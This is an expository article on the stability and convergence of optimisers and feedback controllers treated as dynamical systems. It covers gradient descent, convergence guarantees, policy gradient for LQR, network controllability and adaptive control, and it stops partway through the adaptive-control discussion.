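# Stability and convergence of optimisation in low-dimensional and high-dimensional systems

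## Optimisers and controllers as dynamical systems

An optimiser adjusts a list of numbers in small steps to reduce the value of some function of them. In neural network training, the numbers are the network's weights and the function is its error on the training data. A controller measures the state of a system and pushes it toward a desired state, for example to keep a rocket upright or a room at 20 °C. Optimisation and control both study dynamical systems, which are rules that act repeatedly on a state. The usual questions about a dynamical system are whether it settles down (convergence) and whether it comes back after a small push (stability). A system that does not settle may cycle, wander without repeating, or run off to infinity.

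### The rule and its state

Gradient descent, the basic optimiser of machine learning, repeats one update:

x → x − η∇f(x)

Here x is the list of numbers and f is the cost function, called the loss in machine learning. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far each update moves. For the one-variable loss f(x) = x², the slope is 2x, so every update multiplies x by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, x goes from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and approaches the minimum at 0.

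In control theory, the system being controlled is called the plant. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines its state as the variables that together suffice to predict its future motion. The state space is the set of all possible states, and its dimension is how many numbers it takes to specify one. A pendulum needs two, its angle and its angular velocity, because the angle alone doesn't show which way it is swinging. The plant obeys dx/dt = g(x, u), where x is the state and u is the input from outside. A feedback controller is a formula u = α(x) that computes the input from the state. Substituting it gives dx/dt = g(x, α(x)), which has no outside input, so the plant and controller together form a single dynamical system on the state space.

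Gradient descent can be described as a feedback loop. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *A Backstepping Framework for Unconstrained Accelerated Optimization Algorithms*, split it into a plant that adds up its inputs, x → x + ηu, and a controller, u = −∇f(x). A thermostat that checks the room every ten minutes and supplies heat in proportion to the shortfall works the same way. If each correction removes a fraction c of the error and the room loses no heat, the error is multiplied by 1 − c at each check, just as x is at each step of gradient descent on f(x) = x², with c = 2η.

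The state space can have more dimensions than the problem has parameters. Momentum methods carry part of the previous step over into the next one, so they need the last two points to compute a new one. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (2026) therefore takes a pair of successive points as the state, which gives a problem with n parameters a state space of dimension 2n. *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) treats feedback optimisation, in which the optimiser is also the controller and a descent step sets the input of a running nonlinear plant. The state then includes the plant's variables as well as the optimiser's.

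### Where the motion ends up

An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Gradient descent has one wherever the gradient is zero, and a pendulum has one hanging down and one balanced upright. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), begin with a pendulum so heavily damped, as if by molasses, that its angle alone specifies its state. Released from any angle except upright, it sinks to the bottom and stays there. The hanging position is therefore an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and stay near. Its basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it, is the open interval of angles from −π to π.

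The definition of an attractor requires stability as well as convergence because a state can attract trajectories without being stable. Tedrake describes a controller that pumps energy into a pendulum until it swings up to the top. Trajectories approach the upright position, but a slight disturbance there can send the pendulum all the way round the circle before it returns, so a practical design switches to a different controller near the top.

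An attractor can be a point, a cycle or a chaotic set. A thermostat that turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C drives the room into a cycle, a loop of states that repeats forever, where each state is the temperature plus whether the heater is on. Gradient descent can have a chaotic attractor even on a simple loss. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies gradient descent on f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4, which has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, separated by a hump at 0. With small steps, the iterates settle in a valley. For many step sizes between about 1.3 and 2, they keep jumping within a bounded range and never repeat.

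Chaos is bounded deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, and a positive value indicates chaos. On the double-well loss with η = 0.25, the distance between two nearby points close to a minimum halves at every step, so the exponent is ln ½, about −0.69. Hofmann shows that at η = 2 a change of variable turns the update into one that triples an angle. The exponent is then ln 3, about 1.1, and an error of one part in a billion makes the prediction useless after about nineteen steps.

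Basins can also be much more complicated than an interval. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of systems with several attractors, computes the basins of a lightly damped pendulum under a periodic push. At one setting, the pendulum has three basins with a common fractal boundary, and every point on that boundary borders all three. Near such a boundary, the equation still determines the outcome, but no realistic measurement of the starting state would be precise enough to predict it.

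A bifurcation is a change in the number, type or stability of attractors as a parameter varies. The pendulum in molasses has a bifurcation if a motor applies a constant torque. While the torque is weak, each turn contains one stable and one unstable equilibrium. As the torque increases, the two equilibria move toward each other. They merge when the torque equals the largest torque gravity can exert. Above that torque there is no equilibrium, and the pendulum turns for ever.

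A phase transition is also an abrupt change, but in the collective behaviour of many parts, so a single pendulum can bifurcate but cannot undergo a phase transition. In 1665 Huygens saw two pendulum clocks on a common beam settle into swinging in opposite directions because the beam's small movements coupled them. The Kuramoto model extends this to any number of oscillators, each with its own natural frequency and a pull toward the others. Farid (2026) recounts in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that collective synchrony appears once the pull exceeds a critical strength, which depends on how widely the frequencies are spread. This transition is gradual with a dozen oscillators and becomes sharp only in the limit of infinitely many.

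### The linear stability test

We can usually calculate whether an equilibrium is stable. Almost any smooth rule is approximately linear near an equilibrium, and the Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives, describes how small displacements grow or shrink. An eigenvector of the Jacobian is a direction that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation.

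The stability condition on the eigenvalues depends on whether time is discrete or continuous. A map moves the state in discrete steps, and each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by the eigenvalue μ, so the displacement decays if |μ| < 1. For every such displacement to decay, all eigenvalues must lie inside the unit circle of the complex plane. A flow moves the state continuously, and a displacement along an eigenvector evolves as e^(st), where s is the eigenvalue, so it decays if the real part of s is negative.

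A lightly damped pendulum follows θ″ + 0.2θ′ + sin θ = 0, in units where gravity and length drop out. Linearised at the bottom, the equation has eigenvalues −0.1 ± 0.995i, so small swings decay slowly. At the top, the eigenvalues are 0.905 and −1.105. The top is unstable because one positive eigenvalue is enough for instability, however strongly the other direction contracts.

For gradient descent the Jacobian is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian measures curvature; for f(x) = x² it is 2. Its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Each eigenvalue λ of H gives the Jacobian an eigenvalue 1 − ηλ, so a strict minimum is linearly stable when the sharpness is below 2/η (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2025, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*).

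The test applies only near the equilibrium and does not measure the size of the basin. It is also inconclusive when an eigenvalue lies exactly on the stability boundary, which happens routinely in modern networks. If a network has more parameters than its training data can determine, its perfect solutions typically form a continuous surface. Moving along that surface does not change the training loss, so those directions have eigenvalue exactly 1. Chemnitz and colleagues therefore apply the test only to the directions that lead off the surface.

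### What happens when a flow becomes a map

The continuous counterpart of gradient descent is the gradient flow dx/dt = −∇f(x). Along the flow, the loss f falls at the rate |∇f|², which is positive everywhere except at an equilibrium. The loss is therefore a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory. This rules out cycles, because a cycle would have to return to an earlier, higher loss. Every strict minimum is stable under the flow, however sharp it is.

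Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for differential equations, applied to this flow. It computes the velocity, moves in a straight line at that constant velocity for a time η, and then computes the velocity again. A flow on a line cannot oscillate, because to turn back it would have to pass through a point where its velocity is zero, and it would stop there. Gradient descent is a discrete map and can jump over that point, which accounts for most of the behaviour it has that the flow lacks.

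Euler's method turns each eigenvalue s of the flow into 1 + ηs, which lies inside the unit circle only if s lies inside a disc of radius 1/η centred on −1/η. The flow itself is stable if every s lies in the left half of the plane. As η shrinks, the disc grows to fill that half-plane, which is why small steps preserve the flow's stability. For any fixed η, however, some stable flows have eigenvalues outside the disc. Once the time step exceeds 0.2, this is true of the lightly damped pendulum, and its simulated swings grow even though a real pendulum would come to rest. With no damping at all, the simulated swings grow at every step size.

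A finite step size also changes the basins of attraction. On the double-well loss, the flow from x = 2 converges to the nearer minimum at 1, but gradient descent with η = 0.5 computes 2 − 0.5 · 2 · (4 − 1) = −1 and reaches the other minimum in one step. From x = 2.3, the flow still converges, but gradient descent overshoots to about −2.6 and then diverges, even though both minima pass the linear stability test at this step size.

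The approximation causes this, not the use of a map, since a map can also represent a flow faithfully. Wagemakers reduces the periodically pushed pendulum to a map by recording its state once per push, as a stroboscope would. The motion between records still follows the true equation, so the map reproduces the flow's behaviour without adding any.

### Four differences to keep apart

When an optimiser or a controller misbehaves, it usually differs from the textbook case in several ways at once.

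Step size is the easiest factor to isolate. Gradient descent on x² is linear and one-dimensional and follows the gradient of a single function, but it still diverges if the step size η is above 1. Its only other behaviours are converging, when η is below 1, and flipping between two values, when η is exactly 1.

Iterates can stay irregular and bounded indefinitely only if the update rule is nonlinear. A linear map stretches by the same factors everywhere, so a growing displacement grows without limit. In the double well, the slope steepens with distance, which sends distant iterates back for a range of step sizes. Nonlinearity also allows several attractors, even in a flow, which has no step size.

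Smooth flows need more dimensions than maps to be chaotic. A flow on a line can only approach an equilibrium or diverge. A smooth flow on a plane can also cycle, but the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos, so a chaotic smooth flow needs at least three dimensions. A map can be chaotic in one dimension, as gradient descent on the double well demonstrates.

The remaining difference is whether the updates all descend one function. A gradient system always moves downhill on a single fixed function. That function's Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and small displacements near a minimum cannot rotate. If one player adjusts x to lower the product xy while another adjusts y to raise it, each follows a gradient, but their updates do not descend a common function. In continuous time the pair circles the origin, under the same equations as small swings of an undamped pendulum.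 *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) treats games of this kind as maps on the players' joint state and applies the same unit-circle test to them. Gradient descent on a single function can also end uphill if the step is large enough. Hofmann finds that the double-well loss can rise on some steps once η passes about 0.83, although the minima stay stable up to η = 1. The step size causes these rises, since shorter steps would descend the same function.

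Training a large neural network can involve large steps, a nonlinear loss and billions of dimensions. If the network trains against another network, the two also have no common function to descend. Observing divergence is not enough to identify which of these four properties caused it, so we need to determine which property causes which failure.

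## What the convergence guarantees prove, and what they assume

Convergence proofs for gradient descent depend on an assumption about curvature. Each update uses the gradient at one point to choose a whole step, which works only if the gradient does not change too much along that step. The easiest case is a quadratic loss, which has the same curvature everywhere.

### Quadratic losses

A quadratic loss with its minimum at the origin has the form f(x) = ½xᵀHx, where the Hessian H is constant and its eigenvalues are all positive. For this loss, the linear stability test is exact at any distance from the minimum. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. These components of the error evolve independently, and the slowest to shrink determines the overall rate, as *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) sets out. A component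 shrinks only if η is below 2/λ, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size.

The function f(x, y) = ½(x² + 100y²) is a long valley with curvature 1 along its floor and 100 across it. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 100η, so convergence requires η below 2/100 = 0.02. At η = 0.021, each step multiplies y by −1.1. After 100 steps, y is about 13,800 times as large as at the start, even though x shrinks at every step.

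The best constant step makes the two factors equal in size. Solving 1 − η = 100η − 1 gives η = 2/101, or about 0.0198. Both components then shrink to 99/101 of their size at each step, and a thousandfold reduction takes about 345 steps. *Pursuing Optimal Stepsize in Adaptive Gradient-Based Quadratic Optimization* (2026) gives the rate as a function of the step size. With smallest curvature μ and largest curvature L, the factor is 1 − μη below the best step and Lη − 1 above it. In the valley, the factor therefore worsens a hundred times as fast above the best step as below it. Cutting η to 0.01 doubles the number of steps to about 690, while raising η more than 1% above its best value exceeds the limit and makes y diverge.

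The condition number is κ = L/μ. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) derives (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) as the best factor for a general quadratic, so the number of steps grows in proportion to κ when κ is large.

None of these formulas includes the number of dimensions. If we add a million directions with curvatures between 1 and 100, the limit is still 0.02, the best step is still 2/101, and the length of the error vector still shrinks at least as fast as before. Even one extra direction matters if its curvature lies outside that range. A curvature of 200 would halve the limit to 0.01. A curvature of 0.01 would not change the limit but would raise κ to 10,000, and the thousandfold reduction would take about 34,500 steps.

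The limit applies to a constant step, and single steps can safely exceed it. Starting in the valley at (1, 1), a step with η = 1 sends x to 0 and y to −99, which raises the loss from 50.5 to 490,050. A second step with η = 0.01 sends y to 0, reaching the exact minimum. This method needs one step for every distinct curvature, so it is impractical when there are a million of them. Schedules that use only the range of curvatures can still converge faster than a constant step. On quadratics, step sizes derived from Chebyshev polynomials reduce the number of steps needed from order κ to order √κ, the same order that momentum achieves.

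Varying the step size helps less outside quadratics. For the class of functions whose curvature lies between μ and L everywhere, the known "silver" schedule needs a number of steps of order κ to the power 0.786. Jeong and Hong (2026) prove in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* that no schedule fixed in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Individual steps of the silver schedule need not lower the loss, so a rise on one step is not evidence of divergence.

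### The descent lemma

On most losses the curvature varies from place to place. The usual assumption is that the gradient is L-Lipschitz, which means |∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. For a twice-differentiable loss, this puts every eigenvalue of the Hessian between −L and L. The descent lemma then limits how far the loss can rise above its tangent plane:

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + d·∇f(x) + (L/2)|d|²

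To prove the lemma, we follow the straight line from x to x + d. At the point x + td, the slope along the line is d·∇f(x + td). The gradient there differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lt|d|, so the slope is at most d·∇f(x) + Lt|d|². Integrating this bound from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the lemma.

For a step of gradient descent, d = −η∇f(x), and the lemma becomes

f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)|∇f(x)|²

The bracket is positive when η is below 2/L, so the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. This limit is the same as in the quadratic case, except that L is now an upper bound on curvature everywhere. Many texts state the guarantee only for steps below 1/L, as Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) do in *From Stability to Chaos*. The smaller bound simplifies some proofs, and η = 1/L gives the largest guaranteed drop. However, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann,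 2026) proves the result for the whole range up to 2/L.

The lemma also shows that gradients must approach zero if the loss has a lower bound. Each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm, so, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) argues, the loss would eventually fall below its bound if the gradients stayed large. With η = 1/L, the smallest squared gradient norm in the first K steps is at most 2L/K times the initial distance to the bound. This guarantee again doesn't depend on the dimension, but the convergence it guarantees is slow. If L is 100 and the loss starts 1 above its bound, guaranteeing a gradient norm of 0.01 or less takes two million steps.

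A vanishing gradient does not imply a global minimum. The iterates may approach a poor local minimum or a saddle point, an equilibrium that is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others, or they may not converge at all. On f(x) = ln(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic loss used in classification, the curvature never exceeds ¼ and the gradient tends to zero, but x increases without bound. Weissmann's theorem therefore guarantees only that the gradient is zero at any point where the iterates accumulate.

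Stronger conclusions need stronger assumptions. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no negative curvature) and has a minimum, its excess over that minimum falls at least as fast as 1/K. If its curvature is also at least μ everywhere, each update with step size 2/(L + μ) multiplies the error by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), the same bound as on a quadratic.

Gradient descent can also converge quickly without convexity if the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, |∇f(x)|² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*), where f* is the minimum loss. Under this condition, the slope can be small only where the loss is nearly optimal. With η at most 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)|∇f|², and the PL condition makes this at least ημ(f − f*). Each step therefore multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ημ. The function x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the condition even though its curvature falls as low as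 −4. The condition also allows minima that form a continuous surface, as they typically do in large networks. *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (2026) shows that the convergence rate and step limit of the quadratic case also hold close to such minima.

Many losses have no single curvature bound L that holds everywhere. For example, the double-well loss (x² − 1)²/4 has curvature 3x² − 1, which grows without limit. But L only needs to bound the curvature in the region where the loss is no higher than at the start, because a step below 2/L cannot leave that region. A step that left would have to cross a point where the loss equals its starting value, but the descent lemma, applied up to that point, shows that the loss there is lower. From x = 2.3, the region is the interval from −2.3 to 2.3, where L is about 14.9, so the guarantee covers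 steps up to 0.134. The step of 0.5 that diverged from this point was far above that limit. Staying below the limit is sufficient but not necessary. From x = 2, the guarantee covers steps only up to 0.18, yet a step of 0.5 lands exactly on a minimum.

### Convergence to a single point

The loss is a Lyapunov function for gradient flow and, by the descent lemma, also for gradient descent when η is below 2/L. Neither method can then cycle, but a bounded trajectory may still fail to converge to a single point.

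Hong (2022), in *Convergence problems in nonlocal dynamics with nonlinearity*, traces the first counterexample to convergence to Haskell Curry, who in 1944 proposed a loss shaped like an infinite spiral staircase with ever smaller steps. Later authors turned the idea into explicit formulas, the "Mexican hat" functions. The trajectory winds towards a circle, and the loss falls by less on each lap, so the trajectory travels an infinite distance while the total drop in loss stays finite. The gradient tends to zero and the trajectory never repeats, but it repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle.

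The Łojasiewicz inequality excludes this behaviour. Near any point a, it requires constants c > 0 and θ between ½ and 1 (with 1 excluded) such that

|∇f(x)| ≥ c|f(x) − f(a)|^θ

so the slope cannot become too small before the loss has nearly reached f(a). Write g for the remaining loss f(x) − f(a). Along the flow, g^(1−θ) falls at the rate (1 − θ)g^(−θ)|∇f|², which by the inequality is at least (1 − θ)c|∇f|. Since |∇f| is the speed of the trajectory, the distance still to travel is at most g^(1−θ)/((1 − θ)c). A trajectory of finite length must converge to a single point.

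Łojasiewicz proved the inequality for all analytic functions, which are functions that equal their Taylor series near every point. These include polynomials and the squared error of a network of tanh units. *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions* (Absil, Mahony and Andrews, 2005) extended the convergence theorem from the flow to discrete descent. The result covers surfaces of minima, since it requires neither convexity nor isolated equilibria. It assumes that the iterates stay bounded and that each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction of the product of the gradient's length and the step's length. Gradient descent meets the second condition when η is below 2/L. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) applies the theorem to a type of network that retrieves a stored pattern by descending an analytic energy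 function.

Stability also depends on whether the loss is analytic or only smooth. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, prove that if the loss is analytic, the stable equilibria of the flow are exactly the local minima. If the loss is only infinitely differentiable, a local minimum can be unstable, and a stable equilibrium need not be a local minimum.

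These counterexamples probably matter little in practice. *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (Gruen, 2024) constructs a smooth loss on which the flow converges but circles its limit forever. By Gruen's formula, the trajectory completes its first turn only when it is about 10^(−161) from the limit. *Gradient extremals, talwegs, valleys, and directional alignment for generic gradient descent* (Bégout, Bolte and colleagues, 2026) shows that on typical smooth functions, trajectories behave much as they do on a quadratic, generally approaching a local minimum along its flattest direction. This result excludes functions whose minima form surfaces, so it does not cover most large networks.

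The number of dimensions matters to the theory when it is infinite, because even a quadratic can then violate the Łojasiewicz inequality, as *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* (2015) shows. If the curvatures along successive directions are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on without end, every component of the error still decays, but no single rate applies to all of them. With finitely many of these directions, there is a smallest curvature, and the inequality holds.

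### Feedback for linear systems

The corresponding guarantees in control concern a linear system, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where the matrix A describes how the state x evolves without input and B describes how the input u affects it. Linear feedback u = −Kx turns this into x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t). The state converges to zero if all eigenvalues of A − BK lie inside the unit circle. Because the system is linear everywhere, this holds from every starting state, not just near the equilibrium.

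Suppose the state is a single number that grows by 20% per step without control, so A = 1.2, and let B = 1. With feedback, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − K, so any gain K between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises it. A gain above 2.2 makes the state overshoot zero and land farther away than it started, just as gradient descent overshoots the minimum when its step is too large.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises a total cost, the sum over all steps of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q weights the state's deviation from zero and R weights the control effort. The best input is linear feedback, and its gain is found by solving the Riccati equation, an algebraic equation in A, B, Q and R. In the example, with Q = R = 1, the best gain is about 0.79, and the state shrinks to 41% of its size at each step. A gain of 1.2 would bring the state to zero in one step, but the total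 cost from x = 1 would be 2.44, compared with 1.95 for the best gain.

A learning system can instead start with some gain K and improve it by gradient descent on the total cost C(K). This method is called policy gradient, where a policy is a rule for selecting inputs. It had no convergence guarantee, even for LQR, until *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) provided one.

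The cost C(K) need not be convex. Fazel and colleagues prove this for plants with three or more state variables, but an example with two shows how it happens. Suppose the next state equals the input. One controller sets the input to (−4x₂, 0) and another sets it to (0, −4x₁). Each brings the state to zero within two steps. Their average, (−2x₂, −2x₁), doubles the size of the state at every step, so its cost is infinite.

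Fazel and colleagues show that the cost nevertheless satisfies a PL condition, which they call gradient domination, provided the random starting states cover every direction. Any gain with finite cost and zero gradient is then optimal. The proof also needs bounded curvature, but the curvature has no global bound because C(K) becomes infinite where A − BK stops being stable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that, as on the double well, it is enough to bound the curvature where the cost is no higher than at the start. Starting from any stabilising gain, policy gradient with a small enough constant step converges to the optimum, and the excess cost shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step.

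The permitted step size depends on the starting cost. In the one-variable example, step sizes η up to about 0.28 are stable near the best gain. At K = 0.25, close to the edge of the stabilising range, the slope of the cost is about −207, so even a step with η = 0.01 moves the gain to 2.32, which no longer stabilises the plant.

The guarantee also depends on restricting the search to linear policies. *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) gives a counterexample in which allowing piecewise linear policies creates local minima. The optimal policy is still linear and in the search space, but gradient descent can stop before finding it.

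### The assumptions

1. **Curvature is bounded wherever the iterates go.** Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, note that losses in data science generally lack a global bound. Two weights in series, with loss ½(uv − 1)², already show why: the curvature in v is u², which has no upper limit.

2. **The step is below the limit.** When L is unknown, a line search can replace it. Weissmann describes the Armijo rule, which shortens a trial step until the loss falls by a set fraction of what the slope predicts. Neural network training usually omits this check and often continues successfully at or beyond the limit.

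3. **All updates descend one function.** Players with different objectives violate this. So, more mildly, does ordinary network training, which estimates each gradient from a different sample of the data. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the descent lemma does not directly apply to such estimates, so a single step can raise the full loss even when η is small.

4. **The plant is linear and known.** The Riccati equation needs A and B. Fazel and colleagues relax this by estimating the gradient from simulated runs, but they still need a stabilising gain to start from. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2023), in *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, allow a nonlinear part in the plant if it is small and the starting policy is suitably chosen.

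5. **There are enough actuators and enough numerical precision.** If one state variable grows by 20% per step and the input affects only another, independent variable, no gain can stabilise the plant. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and in large systems rounding errors alone can make a computed controller fail.

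## How linear control fails in large, nonlinear or adaptive systems

Linear control relies on numerical precision that is hard to maintain in large networks, and nonlinear plants can leave the region where a linear model is accurate. A controller that learns its gain while running is nonlinear even if the plant is linear.

### Too few inputs

A power grid or a gene network can have thousands of state variables, but an operator can drive only a few of them directly. A linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. By Kalman's test, a system with n state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the system, and the system's own dynamics carry those pushes into the directions AB, A²B and so on. Rank n means that all these directions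 together span the state space.

Almost any connected network with two-way links passes with a single input if every node also has dynamics of its own. However, Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, showed that computing the input can still be impossible in practice. The input that reaches a target with the least energy, meaning the smallest integral of |u|², depends on the inverse of the controllability Gramian:

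W = ∫ e^(At) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt

The Gramian, an integral over the time allowed for control, measures how far a given amount of input energy can move the state in each direction. Li and Liu (2020), in *Controlling network dynamics*, explain that the energy needed to reach the hardest target at a given distance is inversely proportional to the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue. Kalman's test requires only that this eigenvalue is not zero. The Gramian is ill-conditioned when its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, is very large, and rounding errors can then ruin the computed inverse.

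The Gramian's condition number can grow quickly as nodes are added to a chain. Suppose the input drives node 1, node 1 drives node 2, and so on, with no other links. Kalman's matrix is then the identity, so its condition number is 1, the lowest possible. But with a control time of 1, Sun and Motter's formula gives the Gramian a condition number of about 19 for two nodes, 1,200 for three and 170,000 for four. Moving the four-node chain in its hardest direction therefore takes about 170,000 times as much energy as moving it equally far in its easiest.

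Sun and Motter also simulated random networks of 100 to several hundred nodes, with an average of ten links per node and random link strengths between −1 and 1. They computed the least-energy path to a nearby target and counted a run as successful if the path ended within 10⁻⁶ of the target. All the networks were controllable from one node in theory, but every run failed when few nodes were driven. The success rate jumped from zero to almost one when about one node in five was driven. This jump, the numerical controllability transition, became sharper as the networks grew. Driving the most connected or the least connected nodes instead of random ones made almost no difference.

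Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. An accuracy of 10⁻⁶ needs six, so the calculation can lose about ten, which corresponds to a condition number of 10¹⁰. Sun and Motter found the transition close to this value. Extra precision helps little because each additional digit raises the tolerable condition number only tenfold, while the actual condition number grows exponentially as drivers are removed. Sun and Motter compare this to forecasting a chaotic system, where more precise measurements extend the forecast only slightly.

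The computed paths were also very long. Consider moving the two-variable system dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₁ from (1, 0) to (1, −0.001). The input acts only on x₁, and x₂ falls only while x₁ is negative. So x₁ has to go from 1 to below 0 and back, which makes the path longer than 2 even though the target is only 0.001 away. In a network, every undriven node can require a similar detour. When 15% of the nodes were driven in the 100-node networks, the average path to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 long.

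These results concern steering to an arbitrary state at a set time, using an input computed in advance. Regulation is often easier, because LQR only has to bring the state to equilibrium and keeps correcting errors through feedback. A network that settles by itself can therefore be easy to regulate even if it is almost impossible to steer. Whether steering fails depends on how many variables each input has to influence indirectly, rather than on the number of dimensions alone. Steering succeeds in large networks with enough driven nodes, whereas a chain of only a few nodes already has an ill-conditioned Gramian.

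### Where the linear model stops holding

Long paths cause a further problem in nonlinear plants, because a linear model is accurate only near the state at which we compute the Jacobian. Crossing the state space in short hops, with a new linear model for each, does not always solve this, because even a short hop can require a long path that leaves the region where its model is accurate. Sun, Cornelius and colleagues raised this objection in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011). They were responding to Wang and co-authors, who had proposed a short-hop method that year and claimed that it could control any network with two-way links from a single node.

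Their counterexample has two nodes. The input acts only on x₁, while x₂ follows dx₂/dt = x₂² + a(x₁² − x₂²), with a between 0 and 1. The right-hand side equals (1 − a)x₂² + ax₁², which is never negative, so no input can lower x₂. Yet the Jacobian passes Kalman's controllability test at every state where x₁ is not zero.

Sun and colleagues also show that equilibria are an exception. Near the equilibrium of a controllable linear system, short paths are enough, so linear feedback can hold a nonlinear plant near an equilibrium even if it cannot steer it elsewhere. But a disturbance near a stable equilibrium can still grow before it decays. The system

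dx/dt = −x + 100y
dy/dt = −2y

has the matrix with rows (−1, 100) and (0, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so the origin is stable. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the solution is y = e^(−2t) and x = 100(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). At t = ln 2, or about 0.69, x reaches 100 × (½ − ¼) = 25. It does not fall back below 1 until about t = 4.6.

This transient growth happens because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−100, 1), point in almost opposite directions. The starting state (0, 1) is the sum of 100 × (1, 0) and (−100, 1), two long vectors that nearly cancel. The second shrinks faster, so they no longer cancel and most of the first remains. Matrices without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors are called non-normal. Gradient flow near a minimum cannot show this growth, because the Hessian is symmetric and therefore has perpendicular eigenvectors. In a feedback loop, the matrix A − BK can be non-normal,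 so placing all its eigenvalues in the stable region does not prevent transient growth.

In a nonlinear plant, transient growth can make the basin of attraction very small. Suppose we add x² to the second equation, so that dy/dt = −2y + x², and replace the coupling 100 by a number c. The origin has eigenvalues −1 and −2 for every c, so the linear stability test always gives the same result. But an unstable equilibrium lies on the edge of the origin's basin at (2/c, 2/c²), and it moves from (2, 2) to (0.02, 0.0002) as c rises from 1 to 100. The whole basin shrinks by the same factors, 100 along x and 10,000 along y, because measuring x in units of 1/c and y in units of 1/c² removes c from the equations.

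### When the controller learns its gain

If the plant's parameters are unknown, an adaptive controller can estimate them while it runs. The usual design follows the certainty-equivalence principle, which means computing the input as if the current estimate were correct. Mareels (1986), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, works through an example with one output y and one input u, which also appeared as a journal article, Mareels and Bitmead (1986), *Nonlinear dynamics in adaptive control*. The plant, the control law and the update are

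y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·y(t−1) + u(t)
u(t) = −â(t)·y(t)
â(t+1) = (y(t+1) − u(t)) / y(t)

The goal is to bring y to zero. The designer's model omits the term b·y(t−1), so it has one unknown parameter, a, with estimate â. If the model were correct, setting â = a would bring y to zero in one step. Each update sets â to the value that makes the model fit the latest measurement exactly.

The plant is linear, and the control law is linear for any fixed gain â, so without learning the whole system would be linear. Learning makes â part of the state. The input then contains the product of two state variables, â and y, and the update divides by y, so the closed loop is nonlinear.

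The three equations reduce to one for the ratio of successive outputs, r(t) = y(t)/y(t−1):

r(t+1) = b(1/r(t) − 1/r(t−1))

The parameter a no longer appears, so the controller works equally well for any value of a. The behaviour depends only on b, the size of the unmodelled term.

**b = 0.** The model is correct. One measurement gives â = a, and the next input brings the output to zero.

Mareels proves that when b is negative, the gain settles from almost every starting state into a cycle of period two, alternating between a + √(|b|/2) and a − √(|b|/2). The size of the output is eventually multiplied by √(2|b|) at each step, so the output converges to zero if b is between −½ and 0. With b = −⅓, the factor is about 0.82. With a = 0 and b = −0.8, it is about 1.26, so the output diverges even though this plant would settle without any control.

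When b is above 0, the gain becomes chaotic. It occasionally exceeds any given bound, but Mareels uses a definition of chaos that does not require bounded motion.

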